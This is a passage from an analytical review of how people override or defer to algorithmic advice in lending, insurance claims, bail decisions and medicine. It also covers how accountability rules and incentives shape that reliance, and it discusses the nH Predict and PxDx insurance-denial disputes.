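| Comment on business prospects | +0.22 | (+0.02) | +0.47 |
| Comment on family support | +0.46 | (+0.20) | +0.79 |
| Comment explaining a lawsuit or odd cash flow | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Referral by a client or acquaintance | +0.22 | +0.27 | (+0.15) |
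| Officer and borrower from the same province | −1.00 | −1.57 | (−0.31) |
| Application handled by staff in a remote area | −0.60 | −0.88 | (−0.20) |
| Officer behind colleagues on approvals | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer requested documents the AI had processed | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Decision at a peak hour | −0.23 | (0.00) | −0.60 |
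| Decision around a public holiday | −0.39 | (−0.22) | −0.85 |

Soft information helped. One officer learned that a borrower's debts had risen because of a home renovation that was now finished. Another noted that a client's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. On a loan of 100,000 yuan, a comment about family support was associated with a contribution 460 yuan higher.

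Personal ties harmed lending decisions more than any kind of soft information improved them. Loan officers made worse decisions about borrowers from their own province, even though they might know more about them, which suggests favouritism. Results were also worse when the lender's local staff, who help borrowers apply, worked in remote provinces that loan officers had trouble visiting. These staff may have had more opportunity to hide a borrower's problems.

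The lender pressured officers to approve loans and showed everyone's progress in real time on a large screen. An officer's decisions added less value when she had approved fewer loans that day than the typical officer had by the same time in the previous week. An officer can therefore override the AI because she needs another approval, without having learned anything about the borrower.

The researchers attribute two of the negative effects to distrust of the algorithm. Officers did worse with borrowers who had loans elsewhere, even though their screens flagged these cases as complex. The researchers expect the AI to handle complex cases better. Officers also did worse when they requested documents that the AI had already processed. One officer told the researchers that officers with more than ten years' experience had better judgement than the model.

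Neither measure is a very clear sign of distrust. Borrowing from several lenders makes a file complicated, and an officer may handle it badly because it is difficult, whatever she thinks of the AI. The car-loan underwriters also did worse on complex files. Asking for a bank statement may be a sensible check that the AI has read it correctly. Its effect was also no longer statistically distinguishable from zero once the researchers accounted for all the other features together. They did not ask each officer how much she trusted the AI.

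The effect of fatigue is also hard to interpret. The officers' average contribution was close to zero at the busiest hours, 10 to 11 in the morning and 4 to 5 in the afternoon. Tired officers may have made worse changes, or they may have stopped making changes and accepted whatever the AI recommended. The remedies would differ, because an officer who accepts everything needs to check the recommendations more carefully, while one who makes careless changes might do better to accept them.

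Together, the features in the table, the month, the industry and the individual officer explain only about 3% of the variation in the officers' contributions. The features show what tends to help or hurt, but a manager could not use them to predict which overrides will turn out well.

### When loan quality entered appraisals

Until July 2024, the lender did not explicitly consider loan quality when it evaluated officers. It then began to give equal weight to the number of approvals and the default rate on the officer's loans from the previous 12 months. This gave officers more reason to care whether the loans they approved would be repaid.

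The cost of a shared home province fell from 1.57 to 0.31 yuan per 100 lent, and the cost of remote local staff also fell sharply. Comments on family support and business prospects were associated with larger contributions than before. Officers seem to have done fewer favours and made better use of what they learned, as the lender would have hoped.

But the losses linked to being behind on approvals grew. Half of the appraisal still depended on the number of approvals, so officers who were behind now had to worry about both quantity and quality. Losses also grew on borrowers with other loans and at peak hours. The researchers suggest that officers relied less on the AI when their pay depended more on results, and that taking more care tired them out. If they are right, making people responsible for outcomes can increase both the use of soft information and the number of unjustified overrides.

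The lender introduced the new appraisals for everyone at once, so there is no comparison group. At about the same time, it separated the loan department from the department that finds borrowers, which could also have reduced pressure to approve weak applications. The researchers had to drop loans that had not yet matured, which probably removed more loans from the second half of the year and left a less typical group. The appraisal change may well have caused the improvement, but the researchers cannot separate its effect from that of the reorganisation.

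### Overrides in the other direction

At a large American bank, managers changed credit ratings mostly towards higher risk. The bank's scorecard rated business borrowers from 1, the safest, to 15, and a manager then reviewed the file and set the final rating. Harding and Vasconcelos (2022), in *Managers Versus Machines*, examined 37,449 ratings of 4,414 firms between 2010 and 2018. Managers often changed ratings, especially in the middle of the scale, and sometimes moved a firm from 7 to 13.

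The bank had other employees find borrowers and judged its rating managers by how much risk it took on. The Chinese lender judged its officers by the number of approvals, explicitly or not, and they mostly used their discretion to lend more. Two companies are too few to prove that incentives caused the difference, but an override may reflect what the employer rewards, so it should not automatically count as independent judgement.

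Machine-learning models using information available inside the bank reproduced the managers' final ratings with more than 95% accuracy. Financial data mattered most, and assessments of a firm's management mattered less. Much of the managers' judgement therefore followed patterns in recorded data and was not soft information in the strict sense. But the accuracy figure includes ratings that managers left unchanged, so the models may have been less accurate on those the managers changed.

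Harding and Vasconcelos deliberately do not assess whether the managers' changes were right. The bank recorded only 359 defaults and often renegotiated loans before they failed. A model that copies the managers would also reproduce their mistakes.

### A coverage alert in Chile

The closest insurance evidence to these lending studies concerns claims. It does not cover underwriters overriding a price or a recommendation to accept a risk. Alé-Chilet, Atal and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Experts*, studied physicians at a Chilean insurer that insures 2.6 million workers against accidents at work. The physicians decide whether an injury is work-related. If it is, the worker gets full pay from the first day off and treatment in the insurer's own clinics.

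The insurer added an alert to the physicians' computers that warned them when they entered a diagnosis that had rarely qualified for cover. It said the diagnosis had a high probability of being ineligible, but did not take into account how the patient had been injured. The insurer introduced the alert in 25 randomly chosen clinics out of 82 in November 2019 and extended it to the rest three months later.

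The researchers focused on diagnoses for which the answer was not obvious. The alert cut approvals by 3.9 percentage points, from a base of about 35%. The researchers could also measure the quality of decisions, because a small committee in each clinic reviews the previous day's decisions and can reverse them. The alert cut reversals by 1.9 percentage points, from a base of about 3%. Alé-Chilet and colleagues conclude that the alert improved the physicians' decisions.

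That conclusion is only partly justified. For every 1,000 cases, the physicians approved about 39 fewer and the committee reversed about 19 fewer approvals, so about 20 more workers ended up without cover. The alert saved the committee some work, but these figures suggest it also prevented about 20 approvals that the committee would previously have let stand.

The committee is much less useful for detecting wrong refusals. It reversed a refusal in only 0.3% of visits, and it works through an algorithm-ordered list until its time runs out. A physician who wanted to avoid reversals could refuse more claims. If some of the 20 extra refusals were wrong, the reversal rate would probably not show it.

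The physicians' reactions suggest that the alert did more than inform them. Physicians who had been at the insurer longer reduced approvals more, as did those who had been approving more claims than their colleagues. If the alert had worked by teaching physicians which diagnoses usually qualified, it should have affected newcomers most. The pattern fits McLaughlin and Spiess's argument that a recommendation can change what people stand to lose, as well as what they believe.

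Claims decisions differ from underwriting because the accident has already happened and the worker is waiting for treatment. An underwriter who declines a workshop's application also has no committee to correct her unless the insurer sets one up. Still, the experiment shows that a message with no information about the individual case can change insurance decisions.

### Two different comparisons

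The car-loan experiment compares software with people, while the slider experiment compares people who can easily depart from a tool with people who cannot. This difference explains why their results seem to conflict on whether people are useful.

| Study | What it compares | Basis of the comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jansen and colleagues | Software with human underwriters | Random assignment of applications | Software earned more per loan |
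| Costello and colleagues | Easier overrides with harder ones | Random assignment of suppliers | Easier overrides improved payment |
| *The Value of Man in AI + Man* | Officers' decisions with the AI's recommendations | Estimate of the AI's profit | Officers added a little on average |
| Harding and Vasconcelos | Managers' ratings with a scorecard's | Ratings only, without a test of accuracy | Managers saw more risk |
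| Alé-Chilet and colleagues | Physicians with and without an alert | Random assignment of clinics | The alert reduced approvals and reversals |

Someone who is less accurate than a tool overall can still improve its results by overriding it selectively. Suppose a tool is right on 90 of 100 files, and an underwriter working alone would be right on 70. On ten of the files, she has information the tool lacks, and she gets nine of those right while the tool gets six. If she uses her own judgement on those ten and follows the tool on the other 90, the final decisions are right on 93 files.

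Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, found that loan officers' judgment both helped and hurt at one lender. A model that used only the recorded data to decide who should get larger loans would have raised profit by at least 38%. The officers used between 25 and 56 variables, while 147 helped predict repayment, and they overreacted to striking figures in the accounts. But they also had useful soft information, since the part of their decisions that the recorded data could not explain strongly predicted how loans turned out.

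This suggests that underwriters should leave the recorded data to the tool and override it when they have learned something that isn't in the data. The Chinese lender's results fit that advice, since explanations of odd cash flows added value and requests for documents the AI had already processed did not. The advice is hard to apply because an underwriter who wants to approve a loan can usually think of a reason, so a written comment about a supportive family may be new information or just an excuse to approve.

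All of this evidence comes from a few organisations. The Chinese study covers 24 officers at one lender, and the slider study covers one platform. The tools mostly scored structured data, so the results may not apply to a language model that summarises an inspection report.

### Reading an override rate

Managers may be tempted to treat a low override rate as proof that staff are accepting whatever the tool recommends. But staff also rarely override a tool that is rarely wrong. For yes-or-no recommendations, let *e* be the share that are wrong and *o* the share that people override. Even if every override falls on an error, people must have followed the remaining errors, so

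over-reliance rate ≥ (*e* − *o*) ÷ *e*

If *o* is at least as large as *e*, the lower limit is zero. Suppose underwriters override 3% of recommendations. If the tool is wrong on 10% of files, they must be following at least 70% of its errors. But if it is wrong on 2%, they could be catching all of its errors or none. A firm therefore cannot establish over-reliance from the override rate alone. It also needs the tool's error rate to calculate a useful minimum, and lenders often do not know that rate, partly because they never see how declined applicants would have repaid.

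Careful underwriters can still have a high over-reliance rate, because the file and the conversation with the applicant may contain nothing that distinguishes the tool's errors from its correct answers. To judge whether underwriters were careless, it helps to know whether they had, or could easily have found, evidence against the recommendations they followed.

The override rate also changes for reasons unrelated to how carefully people review files. Harding and Vasconcelos found that managers adjusted ratings less over time, and suggest that either the scorecard had improved or the bank had come to rely on it more. A bank could lower the rate by training its tool to copy its managers, who would then usually agree with it whether or not their judgments were right. An insurer whose staff override the software on 40 of 1,000 files has a rate of 4%. If all 40 are among the hardest 200 files,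 and the insurer lets software decide the other 800 alone, the rate among files that people see rises to 20% without any change in their behaviour.

A high override rate can be just as misleading. The AI had recommended rejecting 60.9% of the loans that the Chinese officers approved. This figure doesn't show what share of the AI's rejections they overrode, because privacy law prevented the lender from keeping records of declined applications. The sample contains about 11,260 approved loans that the AI would have rejected. If the officers agreed with another 10,000 rejections, they overrode 53% of them, but if they agreed with another 100,000, they overrode 10%.

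The missing applications have little effect on the estimate of what the officers added, because the researchers understand that officers rarely rejected loans the AI had approved. The officer and the AI therefore agreed in nearly all the missing cases. But those cases would include every good borrower whom both the AI and the officer rejected, so the study can identify bad overrides but not the rejections that officers should have overridden.

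The slider experiment avoids much of this problem because it does not require knowing the right answer for every file. The platform made overriding easier for some suppliers, and the researchers compared how those suppliers' customers and other suppliers' customers paid afterwards. An insurer or bank with a low override rate could run a similar test by dropping the written justification requirement for a random half of its underwriters. Comparing the two halves' results would show whether the requirement had been discouraging useful overrides or preventing bad ones.

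## How fear of blame changes the use of AI advice

A rule that underwriters must justify their overrides makes them accountable for that part of their work. Accountability means having to justify a decision to someone who can reward or punish the person who made it. *Check the box!*, an experiment on hiring, distinguishes accountability from responsibility. A recruiter is responsible for picking qualified people, and she is accountable if someone can make her explain her choice.

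People who expect to answer for a decision might check the tool's work more carefully, as the Danish software engineers did, or follow advice they doubt, as McLaughlin and Spiess's model predicts. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) borrows the term "accountability sink" for a system that absorbs blame, so that nobody can be identified as answerable. For example, a loan officer could deflect blame onto a scoring model by saying that she only followed it. The paper's framework comes from earlier literature and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and the paper doesn't measure how often this happens. Experiments and court records suggest that people's response to accountability depends largely on what they have to answer for.

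### Students who had to justify their flying

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified version of a pilot's job. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a point on a map, and watched four gauges. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenter told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions for another six.

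Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed only 0.18 of the same six. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Yet they had a low opinion of the aid. They estimated that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. They trusted it too little and still relied on it too much when it was wrong. (The aid was useful overall, since students who had it responded correctly to about 89 events, against 84 for the others.)

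Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested in 2000 whether accountability would reduce such errors. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) reports that participants in their flight simulation had to justify their strategies and results. Participants accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both omission and commission. Accountability for a narrower part of the job, such as keeping the symbol on the target, did not have the same benefit. Someone who will have to explain how well they kept the symbol on the target has good reason to concentrate on that task and rely on the aid to monitor the gauges.

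The accountable students could check the aid by glancing at a gauge that was never wrong, but underwriters often have no such gauge. Accountability can make people look at the evidence, but this helps only if the evidence exists and they can interpret it. The bone-age radiologists went back to the X-ray and found nothing that would settle their disagreement with the tool.

*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This is weaker evidence than an experiment that assigned accountability would provide, because careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

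In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the worse aid made more errors, except among students who were held accountable, who seem to have compensated for the aid's extra mistakes. Accountability may not have the same effect with an underwriting tool that is wrong on one file in fifty, because its users would be reminded to check it far less often than students whose aid was wrong on four targets in ten.

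Most of this research took place with an experimenter nearby, which might have made people more careful. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, removed the experimenter from the room. He told half of 40 participants that they would be interviewed after a computer game, and the other half that nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed in how many resources they shared with an automated partner, and in both players' scores. They did not differ detectably in how hard they found the work or how ready they felt to justify what they had done. Wilkins regards the results as inconclusive and notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last. A short laboratory study is therefore weak evidence of how accountability affects underwriters who have been in the same job for years.

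### Answering for the method or for the result

In a 1999 review of research on accountability, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock distinguish accountability for the process from accountability for the outcome. A loan officer is accountable for the process if she has to show how she reached her decision, including which documents she read and why she believed the borrower's explanation. She is accountable for the outcome if her pay or standing depends on whether the loan is repaid.

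Under outcome accountability, a loan officer can be blamed for bad luck. If she approves 50 loans that each have a 10% risk of default, she should expect five defaults. Even if she has judged every loan correctly and the loans fail independently, there is about a one-in-eight chance that eight or more will default. Having an AI recommendation to point to can reduce her risk of blame. Process accountability judges how she made her decisions, so it protects a careful officer who has bad luck and also catches a careless one whose loans happen to be repaid. It also applies straight away, whereas a default may be years off.

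But a good process is easier to describe for some decisions than for others. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three studies in which people made judgements from several pieces of information. Process accountability consistently led to better judgements than outcome accountability on simple tasks, where each fact could be weighed separately, but not on complex tasks, where the meaning of one fact depended on others. Having to explain themselves helped people work out how much weight to give each fact, which is of little use when the facts matter only in combination.

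Both kinds of task occur in underwriting. If sprinklers cut the expected fire loss by the same proportion in every building, an underwriter can state that rule and defend it. If their value depends on what a workshop stores, how high it stacks it and how old the pipes are, she may recognise a dangerous combination without being able to state it as a rule. Process accountability might then push her toward the tool's answer, which at least gives her something to write down. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, likewise treat the choice between process and outcome accountability as a dilemma for managers. They review the experiments that favour process accountability and point out blind spots in that research.

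According to Wilkins, Lerner and Tetlock found that having to justify a decision usually helped most when people knew about the requirement before deciding and did not know who would be listening. Someone who knows what the listener wants to hear can simply say it. Wilkins objects that workers usually know their audience, since it is their manager. An AI tool makes this problem worse, because the underwriter can see from its recommendation which answer her employer is likely to accept.

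Accountability could also make people reject good advice. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla designed an experiment to test this in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*. They hypothesize that people examine advice more critically when they are more accountable for a decision, and so notice that even a highly accurate adviser is imperfect. Because earlier research found that people punish algorithms more than humans for mistakes, they expect people to discount an algorithm's advice more than a human's. If they are right, an underwriter who has to answer for more might check the tool's work and then override too many of its correct recommendations.

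### Kentucky's bail judges

A tool can predict a 7% risk of default and also recommend that the loan officer approve the loan. Most tools provide both from the start, which makes their effects hard to separate. Kentucky introduced predictions and recommendations at different times, and *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used the gap to study the effect of recommendations alone.

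After an arrest in Kentucky, a court officer calculates the defendant's risk of committing another offence or missing a court date. From March 2011 to June 2013, the period Albright studied, the officer added up points from a checklist. A total of 0 to 5 was low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The officer then phoned a judge, who decided within minutes whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail. Judges could hear the risk level but not the points.

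In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for those at high risk. The checklist stayed the same. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

If recommendations affect judges only by informing them, the law should not have changed their decisions, because judges could already learn the risk level. If recommendations also change the consequences a judge faces for a mistake, judges should have started releasing more low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail.

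Albright's model shows why. In it, judges care only about damage to their reputation, and set money bail when

chance of detention × cost of detaining < chance of misconduct × cost of misconduct after release

Suppose money bail leads to detention half the time, and the judge loses 1 unit of reputation when a defendant is detained and 5 units when someone she released without money bail commits misconduct. She sets money bail whenever the risk of misconduct is above 10% (0.5 ÷ 5). If the law then reduces her share of the blame, so that she loses only 3 units for the same misconduct, her threshold rises to 16.7%. A defendant with a 13% risk would have faced money bail before the law but not after it, even though the information about him is the same.

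Among about 131,000 cases, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points at low and moderate risk compared with high risk. This was an increase of about half from the starting rate of 31%, and it occurred at every score from 0 to 13.

Albright also compared defendants just below the high-risk line with those just above it. After the law, release without money bail was 12.7 percentage points more common just below the line. But defendants just below the line also had a more favourable label, and fewer of them had earlier felony convictions. The same differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting this earlier gap leaves 6.2 points attributable to the recommendation, or about 40% of the 16% rate just above the line.

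The law also required officers and judges to discuss the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the effect may have come from judges hearing it for the first time. To estimate how often judges had already used the risk level, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was about 8 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already used the level in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, she concludes that the recommendation increased release without money bail by 30% to 40% for defendants near the high-risk line.

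Her other check is simpler and perhaps more convincing. Some defendants faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, so a judge hardly needed a checklist to know they were low risk. Their rate of release without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that recommendations only inform judges. They are weaker evidence about blame, which Albright did not measure, and she says only that they are consistent with that explanation. Some judges may have followed the recommendation because it came from the state legislature and they thought they should respect the law's purpose. Judges also now had to give a reason for overriding it, although a very short one. Albright does offer anecdotes about blame. Judges in New York told courts that they had released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a prosecutor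 faced calls for his removal after a defendant given low bail killed someone, and critics complained that the bail did not match the defendant's risk assessment.

Judges still went against the recommendation in about 54% of cases involving low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, assuming that 31% of these defendants avoided money bail before the law and that the law raised this share by 15 percentage points. In slides on an earlier version of the study, Albright reports that judges did so more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same predicted risk.

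The effect on jail was even smaller. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools. This is consistent with Albright, who studied the first bail decision. Some defendants could have paid bail and gone home anyway, so waiving it for them does not change who is in jail.

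The main lesson for a bank is that its cutoff between "approve" and "decline" may affect its loan officers even if they already know the score. Kentucky's legislature set its cutoff at 14 points. With the same predictions, it would have had to set the cutoff at 4 to match the rate at which judges were already waiving money bail. If a bank moves its cutoff so that a loan with a 7% risk of default changes from "decline" to "approve", an officer who approves the loan now shares the blame for a default with the bank.

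### When jurors judge doctors

Who judges the result also affects whether following a recommendation protects someone from blame. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice.

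When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more leniently for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended non-standard care, they did not judge the doctor more leniently for rejecting it. This is partly because a doctor who accepts advice to give standard care follows both the AI and normal practice, while one who rejects it goes against both. When the advice is non-standard, the doctor can follow only one of the two. Following AI advice is therefore least likely to bring blame when it agrees with what most of the profession would have done.

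In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, participants judged a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They sided with the patient more often if the radiologist had disagreed with an AI that flagged the abnormality than if she had worked without AI. If the AI had missed the abnormality too, they were not significantly more lenient than if there had been no AI. Participants were more sympathetic to the radiologist when told the AI's error rates, presumably because these gave her a reason for ignoring the flag.

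Kentucky's judges seem to have gained protection from blame by following a recommendation, while the radiologist mainly lost protection by ignoring one. In both cases following is safer than overriding, which is what matters for the blame threshold. If the radiologist follows a false alarm, the patient may have an unnecessary scan, but that is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a missed cancer. Fear of a lawsuit should therefore make radiologists follow flags they doubt, but give them less reason to accept an all-clear.

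When an underwriter makes a bad loan or underprices a policy, a manager or an auditor usually judges the mistake. They know more about the tool than a juror does and may know how often it is wrong. Legal duties can also change what a reviewer has to answer for.

### A written reason for each override

An insurer might require underwriters to write a reason each time they override the AI's advice, but not when they accept it. Evidence from students, judges and mock jurors suggests that underwriters would then follow more advice, both good and bad, without checking it more carefully. This is an inference, because none of the people studied were underwriters working under such a rule.

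In the earlier example of a hundred files, the underwriter would have to explain her eight overrides, five of which were mistakes, and her manager might well learn something from the explanations. But she would not have to explain why she accepted seven of the tool's ten errors. The students in the flight experiment improved when they had to justify their overall accuracy, whereas this underwriter has to justify only her disagreements with the tool. She can avoid having to do so by disagreeing less often.

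The rule also affects her before she decides. If she opens the workshop's inspection report and finds a problem, she has to write an explanation. An underwriter who only half suspects an error may therefore prefer to leave the report unopened.

If the insurer required a reason for every decision, following the AI's recommendation would take as much effort as overriding it, but the difference in blame would remain. The underwriter could also satisfy the rule by writing "agree with recommendation" 92 times, which is quicker than writing eight real explanations and would not show whether she had read the files.

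The harm from the one-sided rule probably depends on how demanding it is. Kentucky's judges needed only a few words to override the recommendation, and they did so in more than half of cases. Requiring a page of justification and a senior colleague's signature would deter overrides much more. But having to write a reason may also stop an underwriter from overriding on a whim, and the reasons can show the insurer what its tool lacks. If most of an insurer's overrides are mistakes, discouraging them could improve its results even though nobody examines the tool's own errors.

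### When accountability leads to checking

The case for accountability is strong when people answer for the accuracy of all their decisions and can check the evidence themselves. Errors fell in both the flight and combat experiments, which came close to these conditions. McLaughlin and Spiess's argument is about penalties that are larger after an override, so it does not apply to a penalty that is the same for every wrong decision.

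Even equal penalties can have side effects. After the Chinese lender began to count defaults in its officers' appraisals, their personal ties did less damage, but their losses at busy hours grew. The table gives the likely effects of several arrangements. Only the effect of holding people accountable for accuracy has direct support from experiments, which were done with students.

| What the underwriter must answer for | Her easiest way to stay out of trouble | Likely effect |
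|---|---|---|
| Her overrides, in writing | Accept the recommendation | Fewer overrides, including good ones |
| Losses that follow an override | Accept whenever she is unsure | More reliance on advice she doubts |
| The number of files she completes | Accept without reading | Less checking |
| The accuracy of all her decisions | Check where the file allows it | Fewer errors, if she has time and evidence |
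| Her method, on files her manager picks at random | Read every file and keep notes | More checking, with most benefit on simple files |

Real employers hold people accountable for both accuracy and speed. An underwriter may have to answer for her accuracy at her annual appraisal and for the number of files she completes every afternoon. The appraisal might make her want to check the workshop's inspection report, but with thirty files waiting, she may still not open it.

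## Disputed insurance denials and what the law asks of a human reviewer

In two American lawsuits, patients accuse health insurers of leaving their staff little room to disagree with software. The cases concern coverage decisions, in which an insurer decides whether a policy it has already sold will pay for a patient's care, rather than underwriting. But like underwriters, the staff had a formal right to depart from the software's answer. The patients say this right meant little in practice, and neither court has yet decided whether they are correct.

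### nH Predict and the 1% target

naviHealth manages the care of patients who have left hospital but are not ready to go home. UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, bought it in 2020. Most of the patients in dispute had Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the government's health insurance for older people. The company's tool, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with records of six million earlier patients, and predicts how many days the patient will need in a nursing home.

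Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, obtained internal documents that set targets for the case managers who follow patients' progress. In 2022, case managers had to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the days the tool predicted, and in 2023 the limit fell to less than 1%. The limit applied to each case manager's patients as a group, so if the tool predicted 100 days in total for ten patients, together they could stay at most 101 days. The company does not deny the target. A spokesperson called it one of several performance measures and said supervisors would look for the reasons if a case manager missed it.

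A limit that tight is easy to miss by bad luck. Suppose a case manager follows 600 patients a year, the tool predicts 17 days for each, and actual stays vary around the predictions with a standard deviation of 10 days. If the tool is right on average and she does nothing to shorten anyone's stay, chance alone will put her over the 1% limit in about one year in three. With a 3% limit, it would be about one year in ten. To be 95% sure of meeting the 1% target, she would have to bring her patients' average stay about half a day below the prediction.

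The 2023 target also counted patients who soon returned to hospital or chose to recover at home, whom the 2022 document did not mention. Their short stays lower the total, so the limit may have tightened by less than the percentages suggest. Counting them also creates an odd incentive, because a case manager's figures improve when a patient gets worse and goes back to hospital.

Former case managers told Ross and Herman that supervisors focused on the length-of-stay figure and that they could be disciplined for missing the target. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including this one. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, so her dismissal does not show whether missing the target alone could get someone fired. Another case manager, who had 27 patients and had recently had 40 in one week, said it was impossible to handle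 every case properly.

The reporters also saw messages from 2021 in which staff complained that the company's physicians had ended payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told the reporters that the company was unaware of these complaints and that it trains physicians to read every document in a case.

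Several former employees thought nH Predict was useful for understanding what a patient was likely to need, but they objected to managers turning its prediction into a deadline. If a survey had asked whether they trusted the tool, some could have said yes even though they thought it was ending some patients' care too soon.

### Who decides, and who is under pressure

UnitedHealth told Ross and Herman that medical directors make all denials, using Medicare's criteria, and that naviHealth did not use a tool to deny care or give staff incentives to do so. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, can approve care but cannot deny it. A coordinator who cannot tell whether a patient qualifies refers the case to a medical director,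 a physician who reviews it individually. The memorandum reports that naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors.

Even if a physician made every denial, a coordinator's target could still affect which patients lose their cover. Suppose a coordinator thinks a patient needs another week. If she approves it, the extra days count against her target. If she refers the case to a physician and says little in the patient's favour, she is more likely to meet the target, and a physician who relies on her notes may never learn that she had doubts. A rule that only physicians may deny care does not protect the patient from this, because the pressure falls on the coordinator who prepares the file.

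The two sides also disagree about how much power the coordinators have. The company says coordinators can approve continued care themselves. The former case managers said naviHealth refused most of their requests to extend a stay.

### What the court has decided about UnitedHealth

The lawsuit began in November 2023. In *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), the patients' lawyers allege that UnitedHealth did not let employees depart from the tool's predictions and disciplined or fired those who did. Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealth's policy documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims, and the remaining dispute is whether the company kept that promise.

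The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017. It must also produce documents on how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the nH Predict tool, but not the tool's source code. The court considered staff incentives relevant to the case. It did not find that those incentives had changed any decision, and it deferred the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

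The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the patients suing UnitedHealth until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected, and says the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August 2026, the parties were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which can bar claims about prices filed with a regulator. The patients' lawyers argued in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that the company could have raised this defence years earlier.

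The patients' lawyers cite an October 2024 Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. The timing fits their argument, but naviHealth took over these reviews in the same month that UnitedHealth began using nH Predict, so naviHealth's staff and rules could also explain the rise. UnitedHealth says that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals, and the court accepted this because the patients' lawyers had no evidence against it.

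The other is the claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, a newsletter article, traces this figure to the complaint, which says that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed and only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, patients would appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180. Nobody knows how many of the other 99,800 were wrong, so anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98% of all denials could have been wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and some may win because they supply new evidence.

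In two cases where an insurer stopped paying for care close to the date an algorithm had predicted, judges found that payment ended too early. In 2019, naviHealth's algorithm predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave her nursing home after 16.6 days. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day, and a federal judge later called its decision "at best, speculative". The algorithm predicted 15 days of care for Dolores Millam, and UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth Group's insurance arm, stopped paying a few days after that. A judge ruled that she was still a safety risk and that her care should be paid for in full. The rulings do not establish how much weight the reviewers gave the predictions.

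### PxDx and the 1.2-second review

Cigna's PxDx system compares the procedure a doctor has billed for with the patient's diagnosis. The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated it together and reported that Cigna's doctors could reject a claim on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month, which would take about 20 hours at that average speed.

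Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. Any medical judgement must have come earlier, when someone decided which diagnoses justified which procedures. Reading each file would change nothing if that rule were correct and had no exceptions, but a doctor who applies it in 1.2 seconds cannot notice an exception. The breast radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed were also in a hurry, but they looked at the images.

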